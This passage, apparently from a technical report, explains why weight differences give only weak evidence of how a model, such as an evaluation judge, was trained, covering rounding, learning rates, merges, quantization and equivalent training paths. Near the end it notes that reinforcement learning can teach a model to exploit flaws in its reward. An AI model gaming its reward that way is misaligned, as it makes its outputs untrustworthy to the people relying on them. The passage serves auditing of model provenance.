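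The number format also creates much of the pattern, because reinforcement learning changes nearly every weight but rounding to bfloat16 hides most of the changes. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning. But an update disappears in bfloat16 unless it is larger than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004, while a typical step in their experiments was about 0.000003. The training program keeps a more precise copy in which small updates can build up, but the published file normally contains only the rounded values. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that over 99.4% of the weights in the precise copy changed at each update.

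If rounding hides small updates, the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, should strongly affect how many weights change. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested this in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* using distillation, where they could change one setting at a time. At a learning rate of 0.00001, 85% to 90% of the student's weights stayed almost the same. At five times that rate, only 52% to 60% did. Whether the student learned from its own text or the teacher's made little difference, which casts doubt on the explanation by Mukherjee and colleagues.

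Piskorz and colleagues also looked up the learning rates behind the original comparison. The median was 0.000005 for the supervised models and a tenth of that for the others, so the two groups differed in learning rate as well as in kind of training. But the learning rate doesn't fully explain how many weights change. One of the preference-trained models, mistral-orpo-beta, used a rate of 0.000008 and left 76.9% of its weights unchanged. The supervised stage of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 used a quarter of that rate and changed most of the model's weights. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that the choice of optimizer matters too, with a simpler optimizer than the usual one changing fewer weights.

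One might hope that the location of the changes would be more revealing than their number. But Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, found that location depends heavily on the starting model. They measured how sensitive a model's own answers are to each weight, a quantity called the diagonal Fisher information. For weight $i$, the expected gradient $g_i$ satisfies

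$$|g_i| \le s\,\sqrt{F_i},$$

where $F_i$ is the sensitivity and $s$ depends on the objective and the data. The sensitivity depends only on the model and the prompts, so the same weights tend to receive large gradients under different objectives. In a small Qwen model about to start reinforcement learning, the most sensitive 1% of weights included 47% of the weights with the largest gradients, against 1% expected by chance.

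A judge with few changed weights was probably trained with small steps, on familiar text, or both. Reinforcement learning is a common cause, but several other kinds of training leave the same pattern.

### What happens when changes add up

All these methods work best when the tester can isolate a single training step. They can go wrong in several ways when the judge has a longer history.

**A missing parent.** Suppose a developer fine-tunes base B on written answers, applies reinforcement learning to the result, and publishes only the final judge. A tester who has just B can measure only the two changes together. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports an average change of about 7.4 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.03 for reinforcement learning, measured as the length of the task vector. If the two changes are perpendicular, their combined length is

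$$\sqrt{7.4^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 7.40006.$$

The reinforcement learning accounts for less than 0.002% of the squared length. Counting unchanged weights doesn't help either. If the first stage leaves 7% of weights unchanged and the second leaves 80%, about 5.6% will be unchanged after both, which is well within the normal range for supervised fine-tuning alone. A model card that names a grandparent as the parent causes the same problem. The misnaming could be deliberate, and *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one of the attacks that a lineage test should withstand.

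Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a missing parent model. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) describes a method that uses several models, each made by a different person who trained a low-rank adapter on the same parent and added it to the parent's weights. Each model is therefore the parent plus a low-rank change, and the method searches for parent weights that make all the changes low-rank. It wouldn't recover U, whose only known descendant is a merge.

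In a merge, separating P's changes to J's weights from U's requires both models. Without them, merging can make the changes look more or less widespread than they were in the original models. If two models trained with reinforcement learning each changed 20% of their weights, and their changes overlap only by chance, their average will differ from the base in up to 36% of weights. An average of five such models could differ in 67%. TIES has the opposite effect because it discards small changes. If someone merges a supervised fine-tune into its base with TIES, keeping only the largest 10% of changes, at least 90% of the weights will match the base exactly. A tester who didn't know about the merge could easily conclude that the model had gone through reinforcement learning.

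Merging could also make WARP's estimates inaccurate. Suppose P was trained on 100,000 examples and U on 1,000, and someone averages the two equally. The estimated mixture would probably reflect how much each model's weights changed and its share of the merge, which need not match the amounts of data.

Traces of the latest narrow training can hide earlier ones. Minder and colleagues repeated their test on models fine-tuned on five sets of false facts, but compared each with the original base model instead of the chat model it came from. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before, so in this case it didn't need the direct parent. But the false facts also hid any trace of the much longer chat training in between. If a judge's maker finished by training it on one narrow subject, a tester might identify that subject correctly and learn nothing about the judge's earlier training.

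Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning may erase what the model learned from it. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) suggests that this happens because supervised fine-tuning changes the weights much more than reinforcement learning does. A judge trained this way would have reinforcement learning in its history, but that training might have little effect on its verdicts.

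**Quantization.** Suppose a 4-bit format stores a group of weights as 16 evenly spaced values between −0.05 and 0.05. The values are about 0.0067 apart, so rounding can move a weight by up to 0.0033. If fine-tuning changed each weight by 0.0001, that is over 30 times the change from training. Nearly every weight in the quantized judge will therefore seem to have changed when compared with the original 16-bit parent. If the parent is first rounded to the same 16 values, only about 1.5% will seem to have changed, because few weights were close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it. Whatever the actual training method, it will look like supervised fine-tuning in the first comparison and reinforcement learning in the second.

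### Why one checkpoint can have many histories

Even a perfect measurement of the weight difference would leave several possible explanations, because different training can produce the same weights. Sometimes the match is exact. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ that earns a reward $r$ moves the weights in the direction

$$r\,\nabla \ln P(y \mid x),$$

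where $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gave to its answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the wrong answers have no effect. For a correct answer, the expression is exactly the step that supervised fine-tuning would take on the same text. A developer who samples answers, deletes the wrong ones and fine-tunes on the rest has taken the same step as one who used reinforcement learning. One of them might call the judge "supervised" and the other might not, and both would be right.

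Fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers differs from reinforcement learning if the developer keeps training on the old answers while the reinforcement learning run samples new ones. Most modern reinforcement learning also penalizes wrong answers. But this example shows why such fine-tuning can leave so many weights unchanged.

In a different experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues found that two training procedures produced nearly the same weights. They trained a model normally, then started again and trained only the weights that had changed the first time. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights in the two finished models matched to within 0.00001, and all of them matched to within 0.0001. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, 90.5% matched to within 0.00001. Quantizing the two models would remove almost all of the remaining difference between them, even though one procedure trained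 every weight and the other froze most of them.

Similar behaviour is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't require similar weights. The model that learned news topics from Wikipedia passages came within eight percentage points of the one trained on real news, although the two shared no training examples. Someone can also deliberately change a model's weights without making it less accurate. *WARP* (Maheri et al., 2026), which is unrelated to the other method of that name, does this to protect people whose data a model is supposed to have forgotten. It reduced by up to 92% the advantage of attackers who could see the weights. Such changes would probably also make it harder for a tester to recover a judge's training data.

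### Checking a claim about reinforcement learning

Suppose a judge's maker writes that the judge "was never trained with reinforcement learning". A buyer might care because reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit flaws in its reward. The buyer first needs to know what the claim covers. Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as reinforcement learning, but many developers don't. The word "never" might also refer only to the maker's own work. The corporate assistant described earlier was merged from three reinforcement learning runs, so a judge fine-tuned from it would have reinforcement learning in its ancestry even if the judge's maker used none.

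If the claim covers only the last step and the true parent is available, the weights provide some evidence. Supervised fine-tuning normally produces a large difference spread over more than 90% of the weights, so finding one would support the claim. It wouldn't prove it, since a short round of reinforcement learning before or after the supervised training could be too small to notice. A small difference affecting few weights would be a reason to ask the maker about the learning rate, the source of the training answers and any merging, but it wouldn't show that the maker had lied.

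The weights can't confirm a claim about the judge's whole ancestry. The tester would need every checkpoint in the chain, including the base model's own starting point, and each comparison would have the same weaknesses. Someone with only a judge and its named parent could say, at most, that the difference between them looks typical of supervised fine-tuning.
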